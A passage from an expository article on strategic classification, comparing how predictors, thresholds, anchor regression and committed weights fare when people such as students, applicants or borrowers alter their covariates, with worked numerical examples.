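The leader has 10,000 cases from each training environment and trains five predictors. Four are random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. Each forest uses a different set of covariates: the colours alone, the colours with the second infrared reading, the colours with both readings from the second pair, or all seven covariates. The fifth predictor is stabilised classification, which searches the data for invariant and predictive sets of covariates without using a graph.

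The agent's goal is a low average prediction. It can choose among 49 environments. One leaves the LED off and the polariser at 0° in every case, and the other 48 combine six strengths with eight patterns. In each pattern, the LED and the polariser each stay off, respond to Y = 1 as in training, or respond to Y = 0, and at least one of them is active. The agent picks the available environment with the lowest average prediction over 500 cases, and the shift and MSE come from 500 other cases.

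### What the agent achieved

The agent could noticeably move the average prediction only when the leader used all seven covariates. The curves for the other four predictors stayed close to zero.

The seven-covariate predictor also had the highest MSE of the five when the agent had many environments to choose from. From b = 0.1 upwards, stabilised classification tied for the lowest MSE with the predictor that uses the colours and both readings from the second pair. They tied because stabilised classification tested all 128 sets of covariates and only that predictor's set passed both filters, so its average included only that predictor.

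That choice was better than the one the causal graph would have suggested. *The Causal Chambers* gives partial information about what affects what in the tunnel. A leader who took every missing arrow to mean no effect would conclude that the colours alone form the stable blanket, because the sensor readings would be independent of one another once the colours are known. Kühne and colleagues tested this on the pooled training data and rejected it, with p-values below 0.001. They suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light reaching all the sensors.

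With such a cause, the readings from the second pair carry extra information about the first pair, which determines Y. The predictor based on colours alone had a higher MSE than the one that adds both readings, even in the reference environment. So the wrong graph made the predictor less accurate here, but it didn't let the agent manipulate the predictor. Wrongly marking the third pair as safe in the graph would have done more harm.

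The conditions favoured stabilised classification, though. The three training environments differ only in the LED and polariser settings, which are the settings the agent later controls, so the data contained the evidence needed to reject the third pair.

### Why most of the curves had to be flat

The agent in the light tunnel cannot affect the outcome, because the first measurement fixes Y before the LED and the polariser change. Like a driver who repaints her car in the insurer example, the agent can change only the prediction. Kühne and colleagues reuse the same 1,000 colour settings and outcomes in all 49 environments, so the average outcome never changes and any shift in the average prediction is a change in bias.

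The curve for the predictor based on colours alone is flat because of this design. That predictor receives the same 500 colour settings in every environment and gives the same 500 predictions, so neither its average nor its MSE can change. The predictors that add readings from the second pair can vary slightly because the device takes those readings anew each time, but the agent cannot influence them.

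The flat curves therefore don't test the central claim about invariant predictors, which is that an agent that controls a cause of Y can shift the average prediction only as far as it shifts the average outcome. Only the simulations include such an agent, and they report errors instead of shifts. The physical test is more useful for showing the damage from using the third pair of sensors and whether stabilised classification can find a safe set in real measurements.

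### Reading the intervention bound

The horizontal axis, b, counts environments by rank, so a steep section of a curve can reflect the kind of environment that has become available as much as its distance from the reference environment.

The advantage of stabilised classification begins at b = 0.1, where three more environments become available in addition to the two at b = 0.05. One of them, with the LED at 19 and the polariser at 45°, closely resembles the second training environment. The other two keep the LED off and turn the polariser to 15° or 30° when Y = 1. In the training data, the LED and the polariser were always on or off together, so this combination never occurred. In these two environments, cases with Y = 1 give a low infrared reading, which the seven-covariate predictor has learned to associate with Y = 0. This probably explains much of its early loss of accuracy.

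The environments added at b = 0.25 are hardly further away than those already available, and none of the 12 then available makes the LED or the polariser respond to Y = 0. Five environments with this reversal become available at b = 0.5, the largest bound in the experiment, all at the lowest of the six strengths. The 25 environments that the agent can never use all contain the reversal too, and in most of them it is stronger than in those five.

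An agent who wants low predictions may have little use for reversals, since turning on the LED when Y = 0 raises the predictions for those cases. An adversarial agent would value them, because they can make a high infrared reading a sign of Y = 0. The light-tunnel results are therefore weak evidence of how much damage an adversarial agent could do to the seven-covariate predictor. The candidate environments also never set the LED above 35, although it accepts settings up to 4,095.

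### Other tests on the same kind of device

*The Causal Chambers* includes a test of invariance without an agent. It compares several models that predict one light reading from the other variables in the tunnel. The model that used only the direct causes, the three colour settings, was the most stable across environments that changed those colours. The test complements the game, in which the colours have the same distribution in every environment.

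*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) also uses the light tunnel to evaluate prediction in a new environment. The task is to predict a three-level variable in one environment after training in two others. In both studies the researchers chose the environments, so neither measures how an agent responds to a particular predictor.

The light tunnel game uses one device, one outcome threshold and the same 500 evaluation cases for all predictors and all values of b. Using the same cases makes comparisons between predictors more precise, because the mix of easy and hard cases doesn't vary, but an unusual sample would affect every curve. Jonas Peters helped to develop the device, stabilised regression and the theory of the game, so a test by another group on a different system would be stronger evidence than a repeat on this one.

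## Is leaving out manipulable covariates too cautious?

A school that predicts mastery from the stable blanket loses accuracy even if no student manipulates a homework mark. Its MSE is then 0.083, about five times the 0.016 it could reach with all five covariates. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) raise this objection to causal predictors in general. The true causal weights give the lowest worst-case error when covariates may change without limit, but changes in practice are seldom that large, so the leader gives up accuracy to guard against environments that may never occur.

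Leaving out a manipulable covariate can also reduce accuracy mainly for a few people. US credit scores count accounts that an applicant may use without being liable for the charges, and applicants can pay some companies to add them to strangers' well-kept accounts. FICO, which develops such scores, announced in 2007 that it would stop counting these shared accounts. According to Kühne and colleagues, dropping them barely changes overall accuracy but significantly reduces it for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. After warnings that excluding the shared accounts might break a lending rule, FICO eventually kept them but gave them less weight.

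A leader who keeps a manipulable covariate can correct for the expected manipulation, reduce the covariate's weight, or both. How well this works depends on what the leader knows about the agent.

### Correcting for a foreseen shift

A uniform shift does not reduce accuracy if the leader foresees it. In the linear student example, students who hope for free tutoring study b less and spoil their homework by b, which biases the prediction downwards by 0.574b. A school that knows b and what the students want can add 0.574b to every prediction, which removes the bias and returns the MSE to 0.016 for any b.

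The correction adds the same constant to every prediction, which doesn't change the differences between environments, so the students' best response stays the same. The predictor is also as manipulable as before, since students can still lower the average prediction by 1.574b from its level in the reference environment. But the corrected average is 0.574b too high in that environment, and the spoiled homework brings it down to the right level.

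However, an honest student who hands in her best work gets an estimate that is 0.574b too high and may lose the tutoring. To get a correct estimate, she has to do her homework worse on purpose.

If the true change in homework differs from the expected one by d, the MSE is 0.016 + 0.329d². Ignoring homework gives a lower MSE once d exceeds about 0.45. A mistake about the students' goal is worse than a mistake about b. If b is 1 and students raise their marks when the school expects the opposite, the correction adds to the bias and the MSE is 1.333, compared with 0.345 without the correction.

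### When agents differ in how much they game

Now suppose that students alter only their homework, by amounts that have standard deviation s and are independent of everything else in the model. The school knows the average change and corrects for it, but it can't tell whether a student with a low mark knows little or spoiled a lot of the homework.

Gaming raises the variance of the noise in the homework mark from 0.04 to 0.04 + s², which lowers the precision that homework contributes. The other covariates still contribute 12.01, so the best linear predictor has an MSE of

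1 / (12.01 + 1.96/(0.04 + s²))

The following figures are again calculated from the equations of the example.

| s | Best weight on homework | MSE with the best weight | MSE with the old weight of 0.574 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.574 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.479 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.257 | 0.053 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.072 | 0.345 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.080 | 1.333 |

At s = 0.5, a school that keeps the old weight on homework has a higher MSE than one that ignores homework (0.083), and a school that cuts the weight to 0.257 has a lower MSE than either. As s grows, the best weight approaches zero and its MSE approaches 0.083, so discounting homework becomes nearly the same as leaving it out. Homework always helps somewhat, but at s = 2 it lowers the MSE by only 4%, and a school might reasonably drop it for simplicity.

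The reduced weight also limits how far students can move the average prediction by gaming. At s = 0.5, if they lower their marks by one unit more than the school expects, the average prediction falls by 0.257 instead of 0.574. Excluding marks from the predictor would reduce this fall to zero.

The variation adds s² times the squared weight to the MSE, so the school is in effect minimising its old MSE plus a penalty on that weight. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the version of this result for all covariates at once. If every covariate X_k may acquire independent measurement error with a variance of up to λ, the worst-case MSE of a linear predictor with weights w_k is

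E[(Y − Σ_k w_k X_k)²] + λ Σ_k w_k²

where the average is over the training data. Minimising this expression is known as ridge regression, a standard way to keep weights small. It isn't quite what the school needs, because it also shrinks the weight on hours of study, where real changes carry over to mastery. Penalising only the weight on homework would fail too, since the predictor would then rely on the prize, which depends on the homework mark. The penalty has to apply to the total effect of a change in homework, including its effect through the prize.

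### Committing to less weight than the data justify

So far the variation s has been the same whatever weight the school chose. But students have less reason to spoil their homework if it counts for less, so the weight itself affects how informative the marks are. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this effect in a model with one covariate x and a linear predictor f(x) = wx + w₀. With some of their symbols changed to match the ones used here, an agent responds with

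x = Y + m · w · g

Y is the outcome and also the value that the covariate would have without gaming. The agent's gaming ability, g, differs between agents, and m measures how easily agents can alter the covariate. For a search engine, Y could be a web page's relevance, x a statistic computed from the page's text, and g the owner's skill at search engine optimisation. One way to justify the formula is to assume that the agent wants a high prediction and that the effort of changing x rises with the square of the change. She then raises x until the effort of a further small increase matches the gain, which is proportional to w.

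The average of g adds no predictive error, because the leader can correct for it through w₀, just as the school added 0.574b. Information is lost only because g differs between agents. If all agents had the same g, x would determine Y exactly.

Suppose that m is 1 and that Y and g are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. With the best choice of w₀, the prediction error f(x) − Y has mean zero and the MSE is

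(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term arises because the predictor responds too little to real differences in Y, and the second because it responds to gaming. Frankel and Kartik give the weights in the table below, and the MSEs follow from the formula.

| Weight w | Weight from a regression on the resulting data | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

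A naive leader who collects data before anyone has a reason to game x finds that x equals Y and chooses w = 1. Gaming then makes the predictor no better than predicting the average for everyone. At w = 0.68, the regression returns the weight the leader is already using, which Frankel and Kartik call a fixed point. The best weight is lower still, at 0.59.

To explain why, they split the error into the part that remains even with the best linear use of x, and the part added by using x in any other way, which we call misuse. At the fixed point, misuse adds nothing. If the leader lowers w by 0.01 from there, misuse adds only 0.0004 to the MSE, because this part grows with the square of the step. The same step reduces gaming, which makes x more informative and lowers the MSE by 0.0064. A small enough reduction in w therefore always lowers the total error, and the leader keeps reducing w until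 any further step would add as much error through misuse as it removes by making x more informative.

Keeping w at 0.59 requires commitment, because a regression on the resulting data gives a weight of 0.74, and switching to that weight would lower the MSE to 0.258 if agents didn't react. Once they do react, the MSE rises to 0.370. A dominant search engine may be able to keep the lower weight. Frankel and Kartik doubt that competing banks can, since any bank that ignores usable information puts itself at a disadvantage. They expect such a market to settle at the fixed point.

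The best weight in this model is always below every positive fixed point, but it is never zero. Even with m = 3, which triples the response to any given weight, the best weight is 1/3 and gives an MSE of 0.556, compared with 1 for ignoring x and 9 for the naive weight. Leaving x out is therefore too cautious here, because agents manipulate a covariate very little when its weight is small. In the student example, however, a student who can spoil her homework without penalty will spoil it by the full b as soon as its weight is above zero, so reducing the weight does not reduce the distortion in her marks.

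The best weight isn't always below the naive one. If sellers of poor products buy the most fake reviews, Y and g are negatively correlated. Mild gaming then narrows the gap in ratings between good and bad products, and the leader may need a weight above 1 to restore it. The leader may also want to predict gaming ability. A college, for example, may believe that skill at preparing for tests helps students later. Frankel and Kartik model this by making the target (1 − κ)Y + κg. With m = 1 and no correlation, the best weight exceeds the fixed point when κ is above 0.38, because stronger incentives to game make x more informative about g.

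With several covariates, the leader can also change their relative weights. Ian Ball analyses this case in *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2020), where agents differ in gaming ability on each covariate. According to Frankel and Kartik, he finds that under certain conditions a leader who can commit responds less to every covariate than at the fixed point. He focuses mainly on an intermediary, such as a scoring agency, that publishes one score and leaves the decision to someone else. Shrinking all the weights equally would have no effect, because a lender who receives a score multiplied by 0.8 can divide it by 0.8. The agency can control how much each covariate counts relative to the others. Frankel and Kartik suggest giving the length of a credit history relatively more weight than the current use of credit if the length is harder to manipulate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight estimated a similar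 model with several covariates and tested it in a field experiment in Kenya.

### Anchor regression

A leader who doesn't know how agents will respond may still have seen the covariates shift in the past. Anchor regression, the method that Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose, uses these shifts to decide how far to trust each covariate. An anchor A is a variable that causes the data to vary but that nothing else in the model affects, such as the school or the year in which a case was recorded. Let R = Y − Σ_k w_k X_k be the prediction error of a linear predictor, and let P_A R be the best linear prediction of R from the anchor. With all variables centred at zero, anchor regression chooses the weights that minimise

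E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ E[(P_A R)²]

If the anchor records which environment a case comes from, P_A R is the average error in that environment, which is the prediction bias with its sign reversed. The first term is then the average within-environment variance of the errors, and the second is γ times the average squared bias.

The tuning parameter γ controls how heavily the method penalizes differences in bias between environments. At γ = 0, it ignores these differences. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary MSE, so the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows without limit, removing the differences takes priority over everything else, and the solution approaches two-stage least squares, an established method for estimating causal effects. Under that method's assumptions, the weights become the causal ones.

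The student example shows what happens in between. Suppose the training data come from many schools, and that all students at a school shift their homework by the same amount. The shifts average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 across schools. The best weight on homework then follows from the earlier calculation with γ × 0.25 in place of s². It is 0.257 at γ = 1 and 0.097 at γ = 4, and it approaches zero as γ grows. In a new school, the MSE depends on how far its students shift their homework:

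| Shift in the new school | MSE with γ = 1 | MSE with γ = 4 | MSE without homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.072 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.301 | 0.100 | 0.083 |

*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) shows that, in a linear model, anchor regression has the lowest worst-case MSE of all linear predictors over shifts whose mean square is at most γ times that of the training shifts. With γ = 4, this covers shifts up to twice the standard deviation in the training data, or up to 1 here. The worst-case MSE in that range is 0.072, and the MSE stays below that of the predictor without homework until the shift reaches about 1.5. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) notes that when the leader observes the anchor, the training data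 determine both the predictor and its worst-case error over these shifts.

The guarantee covers only the directions in which the training data vary. If homework never shifted in the training schools, the penalty on bias doesn't reduce the weight on homework, however large γ is. The guarantee also assumes that the shift is unrelated to the noise in individual cases, so it doesn't cover an adversarial agent who adjusts each mark according to the expected error.

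In another respect, anchor regression requires less than an invariant set does, because it allows the anchor to affect the outcome directly or through hidden variables. It therefore still gives a guarantee when no set of covariates is invariant, although the leader can no longer recover the causal weights.

*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) develops a version called targeted anchor regression for a leader who has a more specific expectation of the coming shift, stated as a mean and covariance. This method minimises the expected loss under such shifts. It corrects for the expected part of the shift, as the school does by adding 0.574b, and discounts covariates according to the remaining uncertainty.

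### When the worst case gives the wrong ranking

Anchor regression and the stable blanket are both designed for the worst environment in some set, but an agent with its own goals may have no reason to bring that environment about. Kühne and colleagues show in Remark 13 that the predictor with the lower worst-case error can then have the higher error in the actual game. In the earlier example with environments e₀ and e₁, the predictor f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)/3 has an MSE of 2/3 if the agent wants low predictions and 4/3 if it wants high ones. The stable-blanket predictor, which predicts 0 for everybody, has an MSE of 1 in both cases.

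The example meets the conditions under which no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the stable blanket. Yet the leader does better with f if the agent wants low predictions, and doesn't need to be certain of the agent's goal to prefer f. If the leader assigns probability p to the agent wanting high predictions and 1 − p to it wanting low ones, the expected MSE of f is 2/3 + 2p/3, which is below 1 whenever p is less than one half.

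The same reversal occurs in the student example without any correction or discounting. The predictor with all five covariates becomes worse than the stable blanket at b of about 0.31 against an adversarial agent, but only at about 0.45 against students who just want low estimates. Between these values, a school that plans for the worst case would drop homework even though keeping it would give lower error in the game.

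### What each approach requires the leader to know

| Approach | What the leader must know |
|---|---|
| Leave the covariate out | Which covariates the agent can alter and which others depend on them, or data that reveal a safe set |
| Correct for the shift | The direction and average size of the change |
| Correct and reduce the weight | The average change and how much it varies between agents |
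| Commit to a lower weight | How gaming grows with the weight, how it varies between agents, and whether the leader can keep the commitment |
| Anchor regression | Which past environments the data come from, and how much larger future shifts could be than past ones |

The size and variety of the agents' responses are hard to learn in advance because agents can't respond to a predictor before it exists. Kühne and colleagues note that in earlier causal models of strategic prediction, the leader either knows the agents' costs or deploys several predictors and observes what happens. A leader who can do neither has a stronger reason to leave out manipulable covariates.

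A limit on how much agents can change a covariate is sometimes enough to justify keeping it. If the school knows that students can't alter their homework marks by more than 0.3, it can keep all five covariates without knowing anything about the students' goals, because even if the students were adversarial, leaving homework out would be better only if they could alter their marks by slightly more than that.

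## What changes when each move costs the agent something?

A school can rely on a limit to how far students alter their marks only if something, often cost, enforces it. Coaching for an admissions test takes money and time, so an applicant won't spend more on it than admission is worth to her. In the game of Hardt and colleagues, each agent moves from her covariates x to the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), the classifier's decision minus the cost of the move. The leader tries to decide correctly for the original x. Because the decision is yes or no, an agent gains nothing from a move that falls short of acceptance. An agent whom f would reject at x therefore moves to the lowest-cost point that f accepts if the move costs less than acceptance is worth to her, and otherwise stays at x.

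### One score and one threshold

Suppose a college admits applicants by a test score x. Without coaching, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applicants with 50 or more are qualified. Admission is worth 1 to each applicant. Coaching costs c = 0.05 per point and raises the score without making the applicant better qualified. An applicant will therefore buy at most 1/c = 20 points.

If the college sets its threshold at 50, applicants who score between 30 and 50 buy enough coaching to reach it. The college admits 70% of applicants when only 50% are qualified, so 20% of its decisions are wrong. If it raises the threshold by 1/c, to 70, applicants who score between 50 and 70 pay for coaching and get in, while those below 50 would have to pay more than admission is worth. The college then admits exactly the qualified applicants.

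The higher threshold doesn't make the classifier less manipulable. If admission counts as a prediction of 1 and rejection as 0, coaching raises the average prediction by 20 percentage points under either threshold, from 50% to 70% under the lower one and from 30% to 50% under the higher one. The college only corrected for a shift it foresaw, like the school that added a constant to every estimate of mastery. A qualified applicant with a score of 60 who refuses to buy coaching now gets rejected.

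### Costs that make the leader's problem easy

With many covariates, the leader could in principle accept any collection of covariate combinations. Hardt and colleagues show that the problem shrinks back to finding one threshold if the cost is separable, meaning that it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function g, which assigns a value to every combination of covariates. Moving to a combination with a higher value costs the agent the difference, and moving to one with a lower value costs nothing. For parents who buy books to impress a school, g is the price of the books they own.

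Whatever rule the leader publishes, agents who want to be accepted move to the accepted combination of covariates with the lowest value of g. If that value is t, every agent whose original covariates x have g(x) greater than t minus the gain from acceptance will get in, and nobody else will. Since only t affects who gets in, the leader can replace the rule with "accept if g(x) is at least t" and pick the t that gives the fewest errors on past cases, after accounting for how agents respond. With m past cases, the leader compares at most m + 1 thresholds. This is fast even when the correct rule is too complicated to learn efficiently.

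The result guarantees accuracy close to the best any rule can achieve against these agents, though even the best may be poor. If the cost of a move is a weighted sum of the changes in the covariates, the classifier uses the same weights, and the past cases determine only the threshold. A covariate that agents can change at no cost gets no weight, however well it predicted the outcome before.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises separable costs as unrealistic because, for any two combinations of covariates, they make the move costless in at least one direction. If one applicant has a high test score and no extracurricular activities, and another has a low score and many activities, at least one of them could acquire the other's record at no cost. Agents usually can't offset the cost of improving one covariate by giving up another.

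Without some such structure, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if moves cost the same in both directions and the leader knows the correct decision for every agent. The leader can't decide about each combination of covariates separately, because accepting one also lets in everyone whose cost of reaching it is low enough. The proof concerns finding a rule close to the best one, within a margin that shrinks as the number of combinations grows. It doesn't rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, one percentage point. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) defines a more modest goal, a strategic local optimum.

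Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that a spammer loses revenue by removing a link but can change the number of words with almost no loss. Their classifier was more accurate than a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming, even when gaming was slight and the assumed costs were partly wrong. However, they calculated the spammers' responses rather than observing them, using costs that they chose themselves and call "rather arbitrary".

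### Who pays for the accuracy

By raising its threshold to 70, the college removes all its errors, but qualified applicants with scores below 70 now have to buy coaching. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost that a qualified person must incur to be accepted the social burden. It counts what she would have to pay, whether or not she decides to. In the example it grows with the square of the distance between the threshold and 50:

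| Threshold | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 0 |
| 60 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 70 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 80 | 10% | 0.45 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general when it costs agents something to move to covariates with a higher chance of a positive outcome and nothing to move to ones with a lower chance. Every classifier then admits the same people as some threshold on that chance. If agents didn't move, the best threshold would be 50%. Any threshold that does better than this one when agents do move also imposes a higher social burden.

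A leader can choose a threshold in between. Raising the college's threshold from 50 to 60 removes half of its errors and imposes a quarter of the burden of raising it to 70. Milli and colleagues give the example of an agency that distributes aid after a disaster. People in need may find it very costly to change their covariates, which is a reason to avoid the strictest threshold, but ignoring gaming would let undeserved aid use up scarce resources.

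Whether the college can commit to a threshold in advance also affects the burden. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose the college's threshold is 60. Everybody with an original score between 40 and 60 then presents a score of exactly 60, and half of them are qualified, so the college has no reason to reject people who present that score. It likewise has no reason to reject people who present exactly the threshold score when the threshold is anywhere from 60 to 70. Milli and colleagues show that the Nash thresholds generally form such an interval, with the Stackelberg threshold at the top. A college that commits in advance to the threshold that minimises its errors therefore picks the equilibrium with the highest burden.

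### When some people pay more than others

Now suppose the applicants belong to two groups of equal size with the same scores, and coaching costs 0.05 per point in group A and 0.10 in group B. People in group B can afford only 10 points. The error-free threshold is 70 for group A and 60 for group B, but the college has to use the same threshold for both.

If the leader sets the threshold at 65, it admits everybody in group A with an original score of at least 45 and everybody in group B with at least 55. It therefore accepts some unqualified people from group A and rejects some qualified people from group B. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* proves that the errors go in these directions if the leader chooses sensibly, whatever relative weight it gives to wrongful acceptances and rejections. The exceptions are thresholds that classify one group perfectly, so that all the errors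 are in the other.

In the example, every threshold between 60 and 70 gives 5% wrong decisions. If each further point of coaching cost more than the last, the college would make the fewest errors at the threshold that suits group A. If each further point cost less, it would make the fewest at the threshold that suits group B. At a threshold of 65, the average prediction is 50%, which equals the share of qualified applicants, so a check of the overall average would find no bias, even though the college admits 55% of group A and 45% of group B.

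*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* reports cases in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs benefits only the leader (here, the college) and leaves both groups worse off. This can happen in the example too. Suppose the college considers it worse to reject a qualified applicant than to admit an unqualified one, and therefore sets the threshold at 60. A subsidy then halves group B's cost to 0.05 per point. A threshold of 70 now classifies everyone correctly, so the college adopts it. It admits the same people from group B as before, but they spend an average of 0.20 on coaching instead of 0.10. People in group A with scores between 40 and 50 lose their places, and others in the group pay more to get in.

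The gap in social burden between the groups also grows with the threshold. If a move costs group B κ times as much as it costs group A, and qualified people in both groups have the same covariates, the gap is κ − 1 times the burden on group A. In the example κ is 2, so the gap is 0.05 at a threshold of 60 and 0.20 at 70.

Groups that face equal costs can still bear unequal burdens, because qualified people in one group may start further below the threshold. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If raising a score costs everyone the same amount per point, a stricter threshold widens the gap in burden. The study assumes the cost per point rather than measuring it, so it doesn't establish how large the burden is.

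### From a cost to an intervention bound

When a classifier accepts people above a threshold on a single covariate, the intervention bound, b, is the gain from acceptance divided by the cost per unit of change in that covariate. The mean prediction then shifts by the share of people who start less than b below the threshold. A leader can therefore sometimes make the classifier less manipulable by putting the threshold where few people are.

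With several covariates, the gain from acceptance limits the total cost of a person's changes. If the leader accepts people whose weighted sum of covariates is high enough, a person will put all her effort into one covariate, as in the student example with a limit on the sum of changes. She picks the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost per unit. Suppose the gain from acceptance is 1, a test score has a weight of 2 and costs 0.05 per point, and an essay grade has a weight of 1 and costs 0.01 per point. She can raise the sum by up to 40 by changing only her test score, or by up to 100 by changing only her essay grade, so the essay is the larger risk to the classifier although its weight is smaller.

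A bound based on cost also depends on how much agents gain by moving. If a new scholarship doubles the value of admission, applicants will raise their scores by up to 40 points instead of 20. A college that keeps its threshold at 70 then admits everyone with an original score of at least 30, and 20% of its decisions are wrong again.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows that a leader can avoid this problem under some conditions by using only causes of the outcome. For example, suppose a borrower repays if her income in thousands plus a hidden amount between −10 and 10 is at least 50. Borrowers with incomes below 40 always default, and those with incomes of 60 or more always repay. If the bank requires an income of 60, anybody who reaches it will repay. If borrowers can raise their incomes by at least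 20, those who still don't qualify started below 40 and would have defaulted. The bank therefore makes no errors, even if borrowers are willing to make much more effort.

The argument holds only if the hidden amount is limited, so that a high enough income guarantees repayment, and if every borrower whose repayment is in doubt can reach that income. If the bank also rewarded a covariate that doesn't affect repayment, some borrowers might spend their effort on that instead.

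### When a larger budget helps the leader

A leader's error can fall before it rises as its agents become able to afford larger changes. If the college keeps its threshold at 70, 20% of its decisions are wrong when nobody can buy coaching, none are wrong when applicants can afford 20 points of coaching, and 20% are wrong when they can afford 40. The threshold is too strict for applicants who don't respond, so coaching at first corrects the college's errors and only later adds new ones.

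In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) found the same pattern in a repeated game. In each period, the leader estimates a private characteristic of the agent from noisy observations of the agent's past actions, and uses the estimate to set an incentive. To influence later estimates, the agent can depart from the action that is best for him at the moment. A budget limits the expected sum of his squared departures, scaled by a constant.

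In their example the characteristic is 1 or −1, and the leader uses a biased learning rule. When the true value is 1, its average estimate without manipulation is only 0.46. The agent would like it to be 3, so he pushes it upwards, which at first brings it closer to the truth. Let k be the budget per period. With the coefficients rounded, the leader's long-run average loss, compared with what it could achieve if it knew the characteristic, is

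0.1461 − 0.0460√k + 1.305k

for budgets up to 0.01. A small departure reduces the loss roughly in proportion to its size, which is where the term with √k comes from. The harm grows with the square of the departure and so with k itself. The benefit is therefore larger at first, but it is tiny. At its lowest point, where k is about 0.0003, the loss is only 0.3% lower than without manipulation. It is back at its original level when k is about 0.0012, and at 0.01 it is 6% higher.

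The effect also depends on the leader's costs, which in the example include 1.5 times the square of the agent's action. If that factor is 2 instead, manipulation increases the leader's loss from the start. More importantly, the effect requires the leader to keep using a rule that it could easily improve by dividing by 0.46, which would remove the bias that the agent happens to offset.

Güçlü and colleagues also construct a rule that makes this kind of correction and averages over all past periods. Over T periods, its worst-case total loss is at most of order log T for small budgets, then grows in proportion to the total budget until it reaches order T. They prove that no learning rule of the general kind they consider can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The leader can use the rule without knowing the budget. A larger budget can thus help a leader whose rule is badly matched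 to the agent's behaviour, but that is no reason to welcome manipulation when a better rule is available.

### People who do not respond exactly

The college's correction works only if applicants know the threshold and respond to it exactly. If they did, nobody would have a score between 50 and 70 after coaching, and a large group would have exactly 70. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that real data often lack such gaps and clusters. US credit scores from 2003 show no jump at 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, and Yelp restaurant ratings show no significant jump where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cut-offs, but this was because teachers raised pupils' scores just over them while grading, and the jumps disappeared after grading reforms.

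Differences in cost between people can't explain the smooth data, because cost affects only who moves, and everyone who moves still stops at the threshold. The evidence from credit scores is weaker than it looks, though. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may use different cut-offs and other information, which could blur a cluster even if borrowers responded precisely. The data rule out an exact response to a single known threshold, but they don't show that people fail to respond. In the Kenyan field experiment by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, participants who knew the rule mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts.

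Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person responds exactly, but to a threshold that differs from the true one by a random error. In the college example, suppose half the applicants believe the threshold is 10 points higher than it is and the other half believe it is 10 points lower. If the threshold is 70, those who overestimate it aim for 80, which they can reach only if they start with at least 60. Those who underestimate it aim for 60 and are rejected unless they already had at least 70. The college then wrongly rejects 15% of all applicants. Any threshold between 50 and 60 would reduce the errors to 5%.

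An exact response is an extreme assumption. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare it, for a single covariate, with all models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and lowering the threshold never causes an accepted person to be rejected. Under mild further conditions, the leader never chooses a higher threshold under any of these models than under the exact response. A leader who wrongly assumes exact responses can therefore both lose accuracy and burden qualified people unnecessarily. In the example, the burden would be zero at a threshold of 50.

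To do better, the leader needs to estimate both how imprecise people's responses are and what they cost. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest collecting information about individuals before deployment to estimate both. But people may become more precise with practice. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance novelists who exchanged tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations. To account for such learning, Milli and colleagues suggest starting from the threshold that would be best without gaming and raising it gradually.

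## Does the response improve the outcome or only the prediction?

In the college example, coaching raises an applicant's score without making her better qualified. Suppose instead that it teaches what the test measures, so that anybody who reaches 50 is qualified. With the threshold at 50, applicants who start between 30 and 50 still pay to reach it, and the college still admits 70% of all applicants. But everybody it admits is qualified, and its error rate is zero instead of 20%. The applicants spend the same amounts and the average prediction is the same in both cases. The only difference is whether coaching affects the outcome.

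Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a predictor f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after agents respond to f] − E[Y]

I(f) is the change in the average outcome. Adding the change in bias gives the mean-prediction shift. They say that f encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. Because this label depends only on the sign of an average, a predictor can count as encouraging improvement even if most of the shift it causes is bias, and "gaming" includes responses that make the outcome worse.

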